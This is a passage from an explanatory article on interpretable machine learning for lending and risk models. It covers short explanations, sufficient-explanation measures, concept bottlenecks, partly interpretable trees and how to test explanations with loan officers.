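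The conclusion that most models already have short reasons is fair for SEV-minus on these datasets, but the two directions can give very different results for the same model. The position of the reference probably explains this. Most intensive-care patients survive, so a typical survivor is far from the model's threshold. It takes four abnormal readings to push that patient over, but giving a high-risk patient one very safe reading is often enough to bring them back. In the FICO data, the typical good borrower seems to be close to the threshold. One bad feature is enough to cross it, while a refused applicant needs almost three typical values to return. A lender that advertised its SEV-plus of 1.01 would tell applicants little about what they need for approval, because they start from the refused side.

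### Training a model to have short reasons

A designer can also build short reasons into the model. Sun and colleagues add two terms to the usual training loss:

prediction loss + C₁ × average of max(minⱼ g(x with feature j copied from r), ½) + C₂ × max(g(r), ½ − θ).

Here g is the model's predicted probability of the bad outcome, and the average covers everyone the model would refuse. For each of these people, the computer finds the one feature that lowers g most when set to the reference's value. If that brings g below ½, changing one feature is enough to flip the decision, and the person adds the minimum of ½ to the average. Otherwise the person adds more, and training adjusts the model to reduce the excess. The last term keeps the reference on the approved side, with θ as a safety margin. C₁ and C₂ set the weight of these aims relative to accuracy. Training a neural network this way took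 roughly two to three times as long as usual.

The logistic regression behind the lender's points gives B a 77% risk of default. Without the missed payment, B's risk would be 44%, below the 50% cutoff, so B already has a one-feature reason. If the missed payment is off limits, the best single change is to lower B's credit use, which leaves the risk at 55%. Training is meant to bring this figure below 50%. But the model gives the same 55% to every applicant with a missed payment, a new job and low credit use, because the change would give B that same profile. The lender can therefore give B this one-feature reason only by approving those applicants too. If the 55% is right, approving them would be a mistake more often than refusing them.

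Shorter reasons can lower accuracy, though the loss may not be noticeable. Sun and colleagues compared four logistic regressions on the Adult dataset, which has 107 columns when each category gets its own. They trained two of the models for low SEV-plus, using a different method for each.

| Logistic regression on Adult | Coefficients equal to zero | Average SEV-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso penalty | 87.9% | 1.95 |
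| Penalty that shrinks coefficients but keeps them | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| Trained for low SEV-plus (both methods) | 0% | 1.00 |

The lasso model used about 13 columns but needed almost two features to explain a typical prediction. The two models trained for low SEV used all 107 columns and needed only one feature (1.00, though an appendix gives 1.10 and 1.01). All three models were right 84% or 85% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can give short reasons without being small.

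Sun and colleagues write that they can reduce SEV "without sacrificing accuracy", but their appendix shows that this depends on the dataset.

| Dataset and model | SEV-minus before | SEV-minus after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 1.21 | 1.03 | 86% | 85% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 1.75 | 1.04 | 73% | 75% |
| FICO, logistic regression | 2.76 | 1.14 | 71% | 68% |
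| FICO, neural network | 2.83 | 1.52 | 72% | 67% |
| FICO, boosted trees | 3.58 | 1.84 | 73% | 69% |
| Diabetes (return to hospital), logistic regression | 1.53 | 1.00 | 62% | 56% |

The gain on German credit is within the variation between splits of the data. The loss on Diabetes is serious because it halves the model's advantage over a coin toss. On FICO, where the reasons were initially longest, every model lost at least three percentage points of accuracy. A lender that adopted the 20-feature model for its accuracy could lose much of the benefit by training it to give short reasons.

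Restricted SEV matters most for people who want to change a decision. Sun and colleagues trained a linear model on COMPAS data and excluded age and sex from its explanations. Of its high-risk predictions, 34.4% had no explanation, because setting every other feature to its typical value did not change the prediction. After they trained the model for low restricted SEV, 3.35% had none, and accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

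Average restricted SEV also fell, from 3.20 to 1.28, but Sun and colleagues seem to count each unexplained case as needing all seven features. Without those cases, the average would fall only from about 1.2 before training to about 1.1 after, so nearly all of the improvement came from people who previously had no explanation.

For almost everyone, the reason became the number of prior offences. Nobody can undo a past conviction either, so Sun and colleagues suggest counting only offences from the last five years. The reason could then expire, much as B's missed payment does after a year.

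### Choosing the reference case

The reference affects all of these figures. Suppose the lender's typical approved applicant uses over half of their credit. That applicant scores 2 and still gets the loan. If the missed payment is held fixed, B can take only the job from this reference, which leaves a score of 5. B then has no explanation, although neither B nor the model has changed.

In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) found the same sensitivity in real data. On the FICO dataset, moving the reference closer to the threshold raised average SEV-minus for a logistic regression from 2.76 to 4.95. A designer could instead make explanations look shorter by comparing everyone with an exceptionally safe borrower. The explanations would still be true, but following them would require larger changes.

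The paper therefore adds two more requirements to sparsity. Closeness is the distance between the person and the reference. Credibility is how common the altered case is among people who get the better outcome. In one of its examples, a 21-year-old with three years of credit history learns that 15 years would have brought approval. This explanation is short and true of the model, but it describes an implausible applicant whose credit history began at age six.

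The requirements conflict. Copying features from a distant reference usually flips the decision with fewer changes, but each change is larger. Changing only one feature can also produce an unlikely profile, because the others stay the same. To improve credibility, Sun, Wang and Rudin keep copying features from the reference after the decision has flipped, until the profile resembles those of people who really get approved, but this makes the explanation longer.

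They also propose three ways to choose the reference:

- Cluster-based SEV sorts people with the better outcome into groups and uses the centre of the nearest group.
- Flexible SEV moves each of the reference's values by up to a set number of percentiles, in whichever direction makes the reference safer.
- Tree-based SEV works for decision trees and considers every leaf that gives the better outcome.

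They applied these to one FICO applicant. The revolving balance is a percentage of the credit limit.

| | External risk score | Accounts in good standing | Revolving balance | Accounts never late | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 69 | 10 | 117% | 90% | – |
| Single average reference | 72.65 | 21.47 | 22.39% | 90% | 3 |
| Flexible reference | 78 | 10 | 9% | 90% | 2 |
| Cluster-based reference | 81 | 26 | 12% | 90% | 3 |
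| Tree-based reference | 69 | 10 | 117% | 100% | 1 |

With the flexible reference, the explanation has one fewer feature but requires larger changes to the other two. The applicant would have to cut the balance to 9% of the limit instead of 22%, and raise the risk score by nine points instead of under four. The cluster-based reference should be closer to the applicant, yet it requires larger changes than the single average on all three features. It may be closer on the other features, but that wouldn't help this applicant.

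The tree gives the shortest explanation, but it is the least useful to someone who wants the loan. It requires having no accounts with a late payment, and the applicant can't undo past late payments. An explanation with two features the applicant could work on would be better. This row may also describe a different model from the others, since the method works only on trees.

Trees have an advantage in brevity. If the other answer to any question on a rejected applicant's path leads directly to approval, changing that one answer is enough, and SEV is 1. A designer can also list every small tree that is nearly as accurate as the best one, called the Rashomon set, and choose the tree with the lowest average SEV. Sun, Wang and Rudin used this method to find trees with an average SEV of 1.00 without losing accuracy. A lender whose best model is a small tree can therefore have both a short model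 and short reasons.

Both papers justify using a typical case by citing Delaney and colleagues' experiments, in which the counterfactuals people created resembled typical members of the other class. Those experiments used images. Someone refused a loan may care less about what a typical borrower looks like than about the easiest route to approval, which is what recourse is meant to provide.

### Short approximations of a complex model

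SEV runs the original model on altered cases. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, instead builds a simpler model that approximates the original model near one case. It generates many altered versions of the case, records the original model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of a chosen number of features to those outputs. Versions closer to the original case count more in the fit.

The features with the largest weights aren't always the ones that decide the prediction. Sun and colleagues tested this on a boosted-tree model of COMPAS data by replacing each person's feature values with the reference's, one at a time, starting with the feature that LIME ranked highest. On average, it took about half of the model's seven features to flip the prediction, and the same was true of SHAP, which also scores each feature's contribution. SEV-minus, the smallest number of these replacements that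 can flip the prediction, averaged 1.13. No ranking could do better than that by definition, but the gap is wide enough to matter to someone who reads only the top item on a list.

Other methods aim for reasons that would hold for similar cases too. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. "Missed payment and new job" is one for B, because everyone with both scores at least 4. In larger models these sets are often too long to be useful. A probabilistic explanation accepts a few exceptions in return for a size limit. Its relevance error is the chance that the model decides differently for a random case that shares the listed features:

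P(f(z) ≠ f(x) | z matches x on S).

This chance depends on where the random cases come from. Suppose B's explanation is just "missed payment", and each of B's other two features has a 27% chance of flipping. The lender approves only if both flip, so the relevance error is about 7%. If each has a 50% chance of flipping, the error is 25%.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, extend this idea to weighted sums. In one of their examples, a customer pays 8% interest because a low debt ratio takes three points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11. A list of the two features wouldn't show that they work in opposite directions. Their method codes features and decisions as +1 or −1 and minimises

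average of ¼(w·z − f(z))², subject to w·x = f(x) and at most k non-zero weights,

where w holds the weights and z is a random variation on the case x. The average is the fidelity error. The condition w·x = f(x), which they call anchoring, makes the sum reproduce the model's output exactly for the person who receives the explanation. LIME has no such condition.

The researchers tested both methods on neural networks for 16 datasets, with ten cases from each and five weights per explanation. LIME's sum did not match the model's output in any of the 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the gap was greater than 1, large enough to put the sum on the wrong side of zero. LIME often had a lower fidelity error because it did not have to match the model on the case itself and could fit the surrounding ones better. Its relevance error was higher than that of the exact version of the new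 method on 15 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On one credit dataset, LIME's relevance error was 4.3%, compared with 0.7% for the exact version. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the number of samples, the new methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

These results are a good reason to require an exact match, but they don't show that a five-feature reason is always good enough. On the Nomao dataset, even the exact method had a relevance error of 22.5%, so the model decided differently in more than a fifth of the cases that fit the same explanation as the original.

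The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), the relevance error is at most

(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error.

With the researchers' main settings, k = 5 and σ = 1, the multiplier is 4.79. On the credit dataset, this guarantees a relevance error below about 51%, although the measured error was 0.7%. On Nomao the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The random cases also aren't real applicants, because the researchers split each numerical feature into four yes-or-no columns and flip the columns independently, which can put one person in two income bands at once. A lender that wanted to know how often a reason holds among its own applicants would have to check it on them.

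| Method | Limit on length | True of this case? | What it guarantees about other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-minus | Shortest possible for the chosen reference, but no fixed limit | Yes, the changed features do flip the decision | Nothing |
| LIME | Fixed | Not guaranteed | Nothing |
| Abductive explanation | None | Yes | The same decision for every case that shares the features |
| Probabilistic linear explanation | Fixed | Yes, the sum equals the model's output | A bound on relevance error, often loose, for randomly altered cases |

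### When the features are pixels

All of these methods need features that mean something to a person. A classifier reads a photograph as thousands of pixels, and saying that one pixel should have been lighter is not a useful explanation. Designers of image classifiers therefore try to keep the last step of the model short.

A deep neural network turns an image into a list of learned features, and its final layer usually adds these up with a separate set of weights for each class. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) replaces that layer with a sparse linear model, leaving the rest of the network as complex as before. The final layer can lose most of its weights without much harm to accuracy. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025), a network for ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled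 photographs, kept 0.24% of these weights and was still 75.7% accurate.

However, learned features have no names. A person who sees that a prediction depends on five of them still has to work out what each one detects. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by making the network predict named concepts first, such as "black wing" or "orange underparts". The final layer uses only the concept scores:

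class scores = Wᵀa,

where a holds the concept scores and W the weights that connect each concept to each class. The designer can make W sparse, so that each class depends on few concepts, or switch off most of the concepts for each image. The second approach is a form of decision sparsity, because different images can use different concepts.

Early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Many newer ones use a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so the designer needs only a list of concept names. But training rewards the model for getting the class right, not the concepts, so it can use "red bill" to identify a species with a black bill if that helps. Researchers call this leakage, because the concept scores carry information about the class that doesn't match the concepts' names.

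Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, proposed a measure that penalises it. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are switched off for an image, precision is the share of the active concepts that human annotators also marked, and accuracy is how often the model gets the class right. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy).

A harmonic mean stays low if any part is low, so high accuracy can't make up for false concepts. The table compares three models on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with 312 possible concepts. The last column is a rough calculation from the averages.

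| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity | Active concepts per image, and how many are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 77.5% | 0.538 | 0.72 | 11, about 6 right |
| Vision-language model, same method of switching concepts off | 76.4% | 0.182 | 0.38 | 14, about 2 or 3 right |
| Vision-language model, most accurate version | 83.2% | 0.153 | 0.33 | 51, about 8 right |

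The first two models are almost equally accurate and give explanations of similar length, so a designer who checked only accuracy and length could miss that most of the second model's reasons describe the bird falsely. Such an explanation can be correct about the model's arithmetic, since the concept called "red bill" did add to the score, but it misleads because the concept has the wrong name. The lender would have the same problem if its model had a feature labelled "missed payment" that measured something else.

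Combining three measures into one number can also hide differences. Panousis and Marcos report a Clarity of 0.63 for a standard concept bottleneck model, but applying their formula to its sparsity, precision and accuracy gives 0.71. That almost equals the best model's 0.72, although the standard model is nearly 16 percentage points less accurate. They also acknowledge that their comparison with other published designs puts some of them at a disadvantage, because those were meant for much larger lists of concepts.

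They then asked 50 people to look at the active concepts for 30 images and judge whether the model had classified each one correctly. People's average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97), but almost as strongly with precision alone (0.94). The reported p-values imply that only eight models went into these correlations, too few to show that Clarity tracks trust better than precision does. The study measured trust as how often people believed a model was right, whether or not it was, so it doesn't show that they could tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

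### What an auditor can't learn from short reasons

An auditor could read the reason for every refusal and still learn little about the model. In the lender's scoring system, all three kinds of refused applicant have a missed payment, and removing it would get any of them approved. The lender could therefore send all of them the same letter: "We would have approved you if you hadn't missed a payment." Each letter would be true and as short as possible. But the auditor couldn't learn from these letters that the model also uses credit use and time in a job, and so couldn't check whether the point for a new job falls mainly on younger applicants.

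This can happen with only three features, and a short explanation can leave out more of a larger model. The auditor could ask for every shortest explanation. That would reveal the point for a new job, because a refused applicant with a missed payment and a new job could also get the loan by having held the job longer. It still wouldn't reveal a feature that is never part of a shortest explanation. Training for low SEV can also make the auditor's job harder. On Adult, the lasso model had about 13 weights to read, while the models with one-feature reasons had 107 each.

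Explaining only the unfavourable decisions also misses faults in the favourable ones. The pneumonia models that Caruana and colleagues studied rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than they were. A hospital that asked for reasons only when a model predicted death would get none for the asthma patients it wrongly sent home. It could also explain favourable predictions by comparing each patient with a typical high-risk patient, but only if someone thought to request those explanations.

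A method that produces sensible reasons may also hide a model's odd behaviour. Sun and colleagues compared SEV with DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals for each case. For one person in the COMPAS data, DiCE found that raising the number of juvenile crimes from one to five would change the prediction from "will reoffend" to "won't". They call this nonsensical and count it against DiCE. It would be terrible advice, but the model's prediction did change. SEV avoided the problem by comparing the person with a typical low-risk case, and suggested one fewer prior crime. That is a better explanation for the defendant, but an auditor would want to see DiCE's, because it exposes a fault in the model.

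Restricting the reasons can conceal bias, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lender adds a point for being under 25 but never mentions age in its letters, since applicants can't change it. A 24-year-old with a missed payment and no other problems scores 4, and the lender refuses. A 40-year-old with the same record scores 3 and gets the loan. The younger applicant's letter gives the missed payment as the reason, which is true, but age was just as decisive.

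In the COMPAS experiment, 34.4% of high-risk predictions had no explanation, which was a warning of this kind. For those people, age and sex alone kept the prediction at high risk when every other feature took its typical value. Training removed most of the warnings, partly by making the model respond more to prior offences, but age and sex were still among its inputs. To find out how much they still mattered, an auditor would have to rerun the explanations with no features excluded and compare predictions for people who differ only in age or sex.

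## How can a designer choose and defend the choice?

A one-line letter that suits a refused applicant is of little use to an auditor, so the designer has to decide whose needs come first and then find out whether the design meets them. This takes five steps:

1. Name the person who will use the explanation and the action it should help them take.
2. List several designs that might support that action.
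3. Measure each design's accuracy at several sizes, and its fidelity wherever a simpler explanation stands in for the model.
4. Watch the intended users do the real task with the best candidates.
5. Record what the chosen design leaves out and who will check it.

### A person and an action

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible. They rate it on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something useful. "Our model helps applicants understand us" is low on both. "If you use half or less of your available credit and stay in your job, we will approve you" is concrete, but it isn't validated until the lender has checked that people who did this got their loans.

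The paper is about deep neural networks, so applying it to a three-line scoring system stretches its scope, but the two scales don't depend on the kind of model. Orgad and colleagues also discuss an objection from David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. They agree that exploratory work has value, but the objection matters little to a lender, which is making decisions about people rather than doing basic research.

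Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that people can do without explanations if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long use has shown that the system works, as with machines that sort post by postal code. People need explanations when the designer couldn't write the whole goal into the training procedure. A lender may want to be fair, for instance, without being able to define every kind of unfairness in advance.

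### Five designs for the lender

The table compares what five designs would let three people do. A layered explanation starts with a short reason and lets the reader open more detail. A partly interpretable model uses a readable model for the easier cases and a complex one for the rest.

| Design | Loan officer | Applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Can add up the score and redo it if a record is wrong | Can compare every route to approval, if the lender publishes the points | Can read every possible decision, but needs outside data to judge the omitted features |
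| Additive model | Can see how each feature counts, but needs a computer for the total | Can find a target for each feature, with help | Can inspect and correct each curve, if there aren't too many |
| Complex model with short reasons | Can check the stated reason quickly, but not the rest | Gets one route to approval, if the lender searches for a feasible one | Needs access to the model, because the reasons alone reveal little |
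| Explanation in layers | Can read one line for most cases and open the detail for odd ones | Can act on the first layer and use the others to dispute the decision | Can use the deepest layer, if it covers the whole model |
| Partly interpretable model | Can follow the full reasoning in some cases only | Gets a complete reason or a partial one, depending on the case | Can read the simple part and the rule for passing cases on, but has to test the complex part from outside |

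A designer can add layers to any of the other designs, but still has to choose which model to use. Anik and Bunt found that layers don't reliably reduce the effort of reading. Their main advantage is that the officer and the auditor can start from the same explanation and stop at different levels of detail.

The small model looks best in the first two columns. A lender whose small model is accurate enough may not need to consider the other designs, which are for lenders that would lose too much accuracy with a small model.

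### Passing the hard cases on

The lender could build a partly interpretable model from its scoring system. Applicants with 0 to 2 points are fairly safe and those with 5 or 6 are fairly risky, so the lender would decide these cases by points alone. Applicants with 3 or 4 points are close to the threshold, so the lender would pass them to its 20-feature model. If they made up 35% of applicants, the scoring system would cover the other 65%, and this share is called the model's coverage.

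Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, use a decision tree as the readable part. Each leaf either gives an answer or defers to the complex model, which they call the black box. Their most thorough method searches for the tree that minimises

error + λ × (share of cases deferred) + γ × (number of leaves),

where the error counts the mistakes of the tree and the black box together, λ is the price of deferring and γ is the price of a leaf. Suppose 100 past applicants reached a certain leaf. The tree's best single answer would be wrong for 35 of them and the black box for 20. With λ = 0.1, deferring costs 20 + 10 = 30, which is less than 35, so the leaf defers. With λ = 0.2 it costs 40, and the tree answers for itself.

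When the tree answers, its path is what Schwartz and colleagues call a sufficient explanation, meaning that everyone who follows the same path gets the same decision. The questions that lead to a deferral are also readable, so an applicant can at least learn why the simple model didn't decide.

The next table gives some of their results. Each percentage in brackets is the share of test cases that the tree decided.

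| Dataset | Accuracy of the black box alone | Accuracy of the tree and black box together |
|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit risk) | 73.0% | 71.7% (82%), 69.6% (100%) |
| German credit | 74.7% | 75.7% (46%), 73.7% (100%) |
| Credit-card applications | 84.1% | 84.5% (78%) |
| Spam email | 94.7% | 93.6% (31%), 90.9% (54%), 83.0% (80%) |

On the credit datasets, the tree could decide most cases with little or no loss of accuracy. On FICO, a tree working alone was 3.4 percentage points less accurate than the black box, and deferring 18% of cases recovered about 2 of those points, although the two accuracy figures come from trees grown in different ways. The one-point gain on German credit amounts to three people in a test set of 300.

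Much of this design's loss on spam probably comes from how the researchers prepared the data, which recorded only whether each number was above or below its median. A separate comparison in the same paper used trees with learned cutpoints and more careful tuning. Their accuracy on spam, averaged over all levels of coverage, was about 94%, up from 87.5%. A designer who finds that a readable model can handle few cases should therefore try better cutpoints before giving up on it.

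The method also worked on photographs of 200 bird species. A tree checked up to eight named concepts, such as whether the bill was black. It classified 57% of the images itself and deferred on the rest to a network that classified them directly from the pixels. The method matched the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model, whose final stage is a neural network with about 60,000 parameters. The tree's explanations are complete only from the concepts to the predicted species, and the concepts can be wrong, as in other concept bottleneck models. The whole tree may also have up to 256 leaves, too many to memorise.

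A lender that wants to try this can start with ordinary software. Schwartz and colleagues compared the exact search with two quicker methods. One grows a standard tree and decides afterwards which leaves should defer, and the other takes the black box into account while growing the tree. Across 15 datasets, the average scores were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. A theorem helps to explain why. If the standard tree is as accurate as the best possible tree, with error R, and the black box makes its mistakes evenly across all kinds of case, then converting the standard tree costs at most

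R(1 − 2R)

in accuracy compared with the best possible design. This is never more than 12.5 percentage points, which it reaches when R is 25%. The limit is loose, and it fails when the black box is much better on some cases than on others. On artificial data where the black box was always right for half the cases and guessed on the rest, the two methods that took it into account did clearly better.

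Deferring only some cases to the black box might even make a system more accurate than the black box alone, because the simple part is less likely to fit chance patterns. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* uses this idea to derive the best level of coverage. The derivation assumes that some hybrid model makes no mistakes, which is unrealistic for loans, and the paper recommends finding the best level by experiment.

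This design could cause applicants a problem that accuracy figures don't reveal. Applicant A scores 5, and the lender could truthfully explain the refusal with two lines of points. If A then pays down the debt, the score falls to 3, and the lender passes the new application to the 20-feature model, which might refuse it. The lender can no longer promise A anything based on the points. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) suggests giving post-hoc explanations to people whose cases go to the black box, and A would need one that included a feasible change.

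An auditor should also check who gets deferred. A new job adds a point, which moves an applicant with high credit use from 2 points to 3 and into the group deferred to the larger model. If most people with new jobs are young, young applicants will more often get the less complete explanation.

### Measuring more than one size

It is better to train several sizes of each design and plot their accuracy on cases not used in training than to compare only a three-feature model with a 20-feature one, which doesn't show how models with five or eight features would perform. If accuracy stops improving at five features, the designer can drop the larger versions and test two or three of the others on people. For a simplified explanation, the designer should plot fidelity in the same way and list the cases where the explanation and the model disagree.

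People may use a longer explanation better than the shortest one that contains enough information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, tested explanations that listed between one and five of the internal features behind a text classifier's output. A language model, standing in for a person, judged whether the classifier's training data had included toxic comments. Compared with no explanation, one or two features did not improve accuracy, but three improved it by two percentage points, four by three and five by four, even though three features already contained nearly all the useful information. Because the judge was not a person, this result is a reason to test several lengths on people, but not evidence that five features are better than three.

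The designer should also retrain each model on different samples of past loans. Orgad and colleagues consider an explanation unreliable if small variations like these change it a lot. If the explanation changes from "missed payment" to "recent applications" between versions, an applicant has little reason to act on either.

### From the model's accuracy to the lender's

If loan officers make the final decisions, the lender's results depend on how they use the model. Let a be the model's accuracy on the cases they review, c the chance that an officer acts on right advice, and d the chance that an officer catches wrong advice. With only two possible decisions, overruling wrong advice always gives the right one, so the share of correct decisions is

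a × c + (1 − a) × d.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Design | a | c | d | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 79.2% |
| 20-feature model | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 75.7% |
| 20-feature model, if officers used it equally well | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 81.6% |

The 20-feature model is right more often, but the lender makes fewer correct decisions with it because officers ignore more of its good advice and catch fewer of its errors. If they kept using it this way, it would need to be about 92% accurate to match the scoring system. If training could get them to use both models equally well, the 20-feature model would lead to more correct decisions. The lender can't choose between the two until it has measured c and d.

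With either design, officers are also less accurate than the model would be alone. If they follow 90% of the scoring system's correct advice, they would have to catch 46% of its errors to match its 82% accuracy. With the 20-feature model, they would have to catch 98% of the errors to match that model's accuracy. The lender may still want officers to decide, for example so that applicants can put their case to a person, but it couldn't claim that the officers improve accuracy.

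The formula weights all mistakes equally. If a default costs the lender five times as much as a lost customer, the lender should measure c and d separately for approvals and refusals and weight the results by cost.

In practice, c and d can move in different directions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice based on several kinds of data and found that adding written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overruled fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which isn't a significant difference. If the advice were right 80% of the time, these changes would raise the share of correct decisions from 63.9% to 67.2%. But the explanations don't seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad. They may just have made people a little more willing to follow any advice, which helps only when most of it is right.

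A high c can also make a design look better than it is, since it includes officers who would have made the right decision without any advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes methods that compare a person's final decision with the one they made before seeing the advice. People under-rely on advice when they start out wrong and ignore correct advice, and over-rely when they start out right and switch to follow wrong advice. Asking for a first decision may make people more careful, as it may have done in one of the apartment-price experiments, so the lender should also test some officers without asking them for one.

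The lender would need about 2,300 decisions with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 79.2% and 75.7%, and more if each officer made many of the decisions. Only about one case in six would contain wrong advice, so the lender could add more of these cases to measure d more precisely, then use the model's true accuracy in the formula. However, officers who see wrong advice in half the cases may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

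### Can a less accurate model be the better choice?

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, show how this can happen even when people behave rationally. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or spends time solving the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs a further λ. If the person is right with probability h when working alone, they should accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least

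h − λ/(1 + β).

For someone who is always right when working alone, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Making the AI more accurate on cases where it is only 60% confident doesn't help the team, because the person solves those cases anyway. A designer could give up some accuracy there to make the AI more dependable on the cases people leave to it.

Training a linear model for the team's benefit cut its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's average score from 0.593 to 0.654 on an artificial dataset built to show this effect. On all four real datasets, which included German credit and FICO, the team's actual score fell with both kinds of model tested, although the score the models predicted usually rose. The designer of a small model can therefore argue that lower accuracy might be worth accepting, but has to show it with data from the task.

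### Testing on the right people

How much testing a designer needs depends on the claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task, such as loan officers deciding on loan applications.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but a simpler task, such as asking members of the public to predict a model's output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It relies on a formal measure, such as the number of features or the depth of a tree.

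The less demanding levels of evaluation are useful because a simple task lets researchers recruit more people and vary one thing at a time, and a formal measure lets an algorithm search millions of models. But a formal measure is most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that it tracks something they need. Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that the claim should match the test. A designer who has counted features can say that the model is small, and one who has tested it with the public can say that people can predict its output. The designer has to test it with loan officers before saying that it helps them make better decisions.

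Two studies of online fraud illustrate such a test. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), professional analysts decided whether to accept real payments that were hard for a model to classify. The method compares analysts who see only the payment details, those who also see the model's risk score, and those who see an explanation as well. This lets the designer separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) made the set-up more like the analysts' actual work and found popular general-purpose explanation methods ineffective in that setting.

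The fraud studies also show why a, the model's accuracy, should be measured on the cases people review. A model that is 95% accurate overall may be much less accurate on the uncertain cases it sends to analysts.

Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without the explanation first, to see how much their decisions could improve. An explanation computed from an applicant's features and the model's prediction adds no information to them, so a perfect reasoner who had both would gain nothing from it. It can help real people only by drawing out information they would otherwise miss. If officers already use nearly everything in the file, even an excellent explanation can't improve their decisions much. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations didn't significantly improve decision quality.

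Comparing an explanation with a fake one is also useful. In an earlier experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words LIME picked raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by seven, with overlapping confidence intervals. Without the random highlights, the researchers could have credited LIME with the whole gain. A lender could likewise show some test officers true but irrelevant facts from the file, to find out whether its explanations help because of their content or because they make people look again. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing explanations with ones that people write, and the lender could ask an experienced officer to write some.

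### Justifications that don't hold up

The most common defence of a small classifier is probably "our model uses only three features". This describes the model's size but doesn't specify a user or an action, so it lacks both concreteness and validation in Orgad and colleagues' sense. A smaller model may not even be better, since Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger one that confirms facts they know.

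Naming the model type is no better, since a linear model or a tree can be too big to follow. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) points out that even being able to work through a model by hand doesn't establish how much effort this takes or how accurate the predictions are.

A designer might instead report that an explanation agrees with the model 95% of the time, but this figure doesn't show who is in the other 5%. If they are all people with new jobs, the explanation is useless to the applicants an auditor might worry about. Reports that users found the explanation clear are even weaker evidence, since people often feel they understand a model they can barely predict.

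A designer who says "We chose the most accurate model" has given a value for a but not for c or d. Citing the law doesn't settle the choice either, because the European and American rules on credit decisions require accurate reasons, not a particular size of model.

### Writing down what is missing

Every design in the comparison leaves something out, so the designer should record what it is while the reasons for the choice are still fresh. Suppose the lender's tests came out as in the invented example and it chose the scoring system. Its record might read:

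> Loan officers use this model to decide on applications and to correct decisions based on wrong records. It is 82% accurate on the cases they review. A 20-feature model was 86% accurate, but our officers made fewer correct decisions with it. Officers catch only 30% of this model's errors. The model ignores 17 features we have on file, including income. Every three months, the audit team will compare defaults and refusals across age groups and look for patterns in those 17 features. We will repeat the officer test after a year, or sooner if we retrain the model.

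The record names a user and an action, and it gives a reason, based on measurements, for accepting the lower accuracy. It also discloses a serious weakness, which is that officers miss most of the errors. The lender could try to fix this with training or a second review. The audit team needs the 17 features the model omits, so the lender has to keep collecting them.
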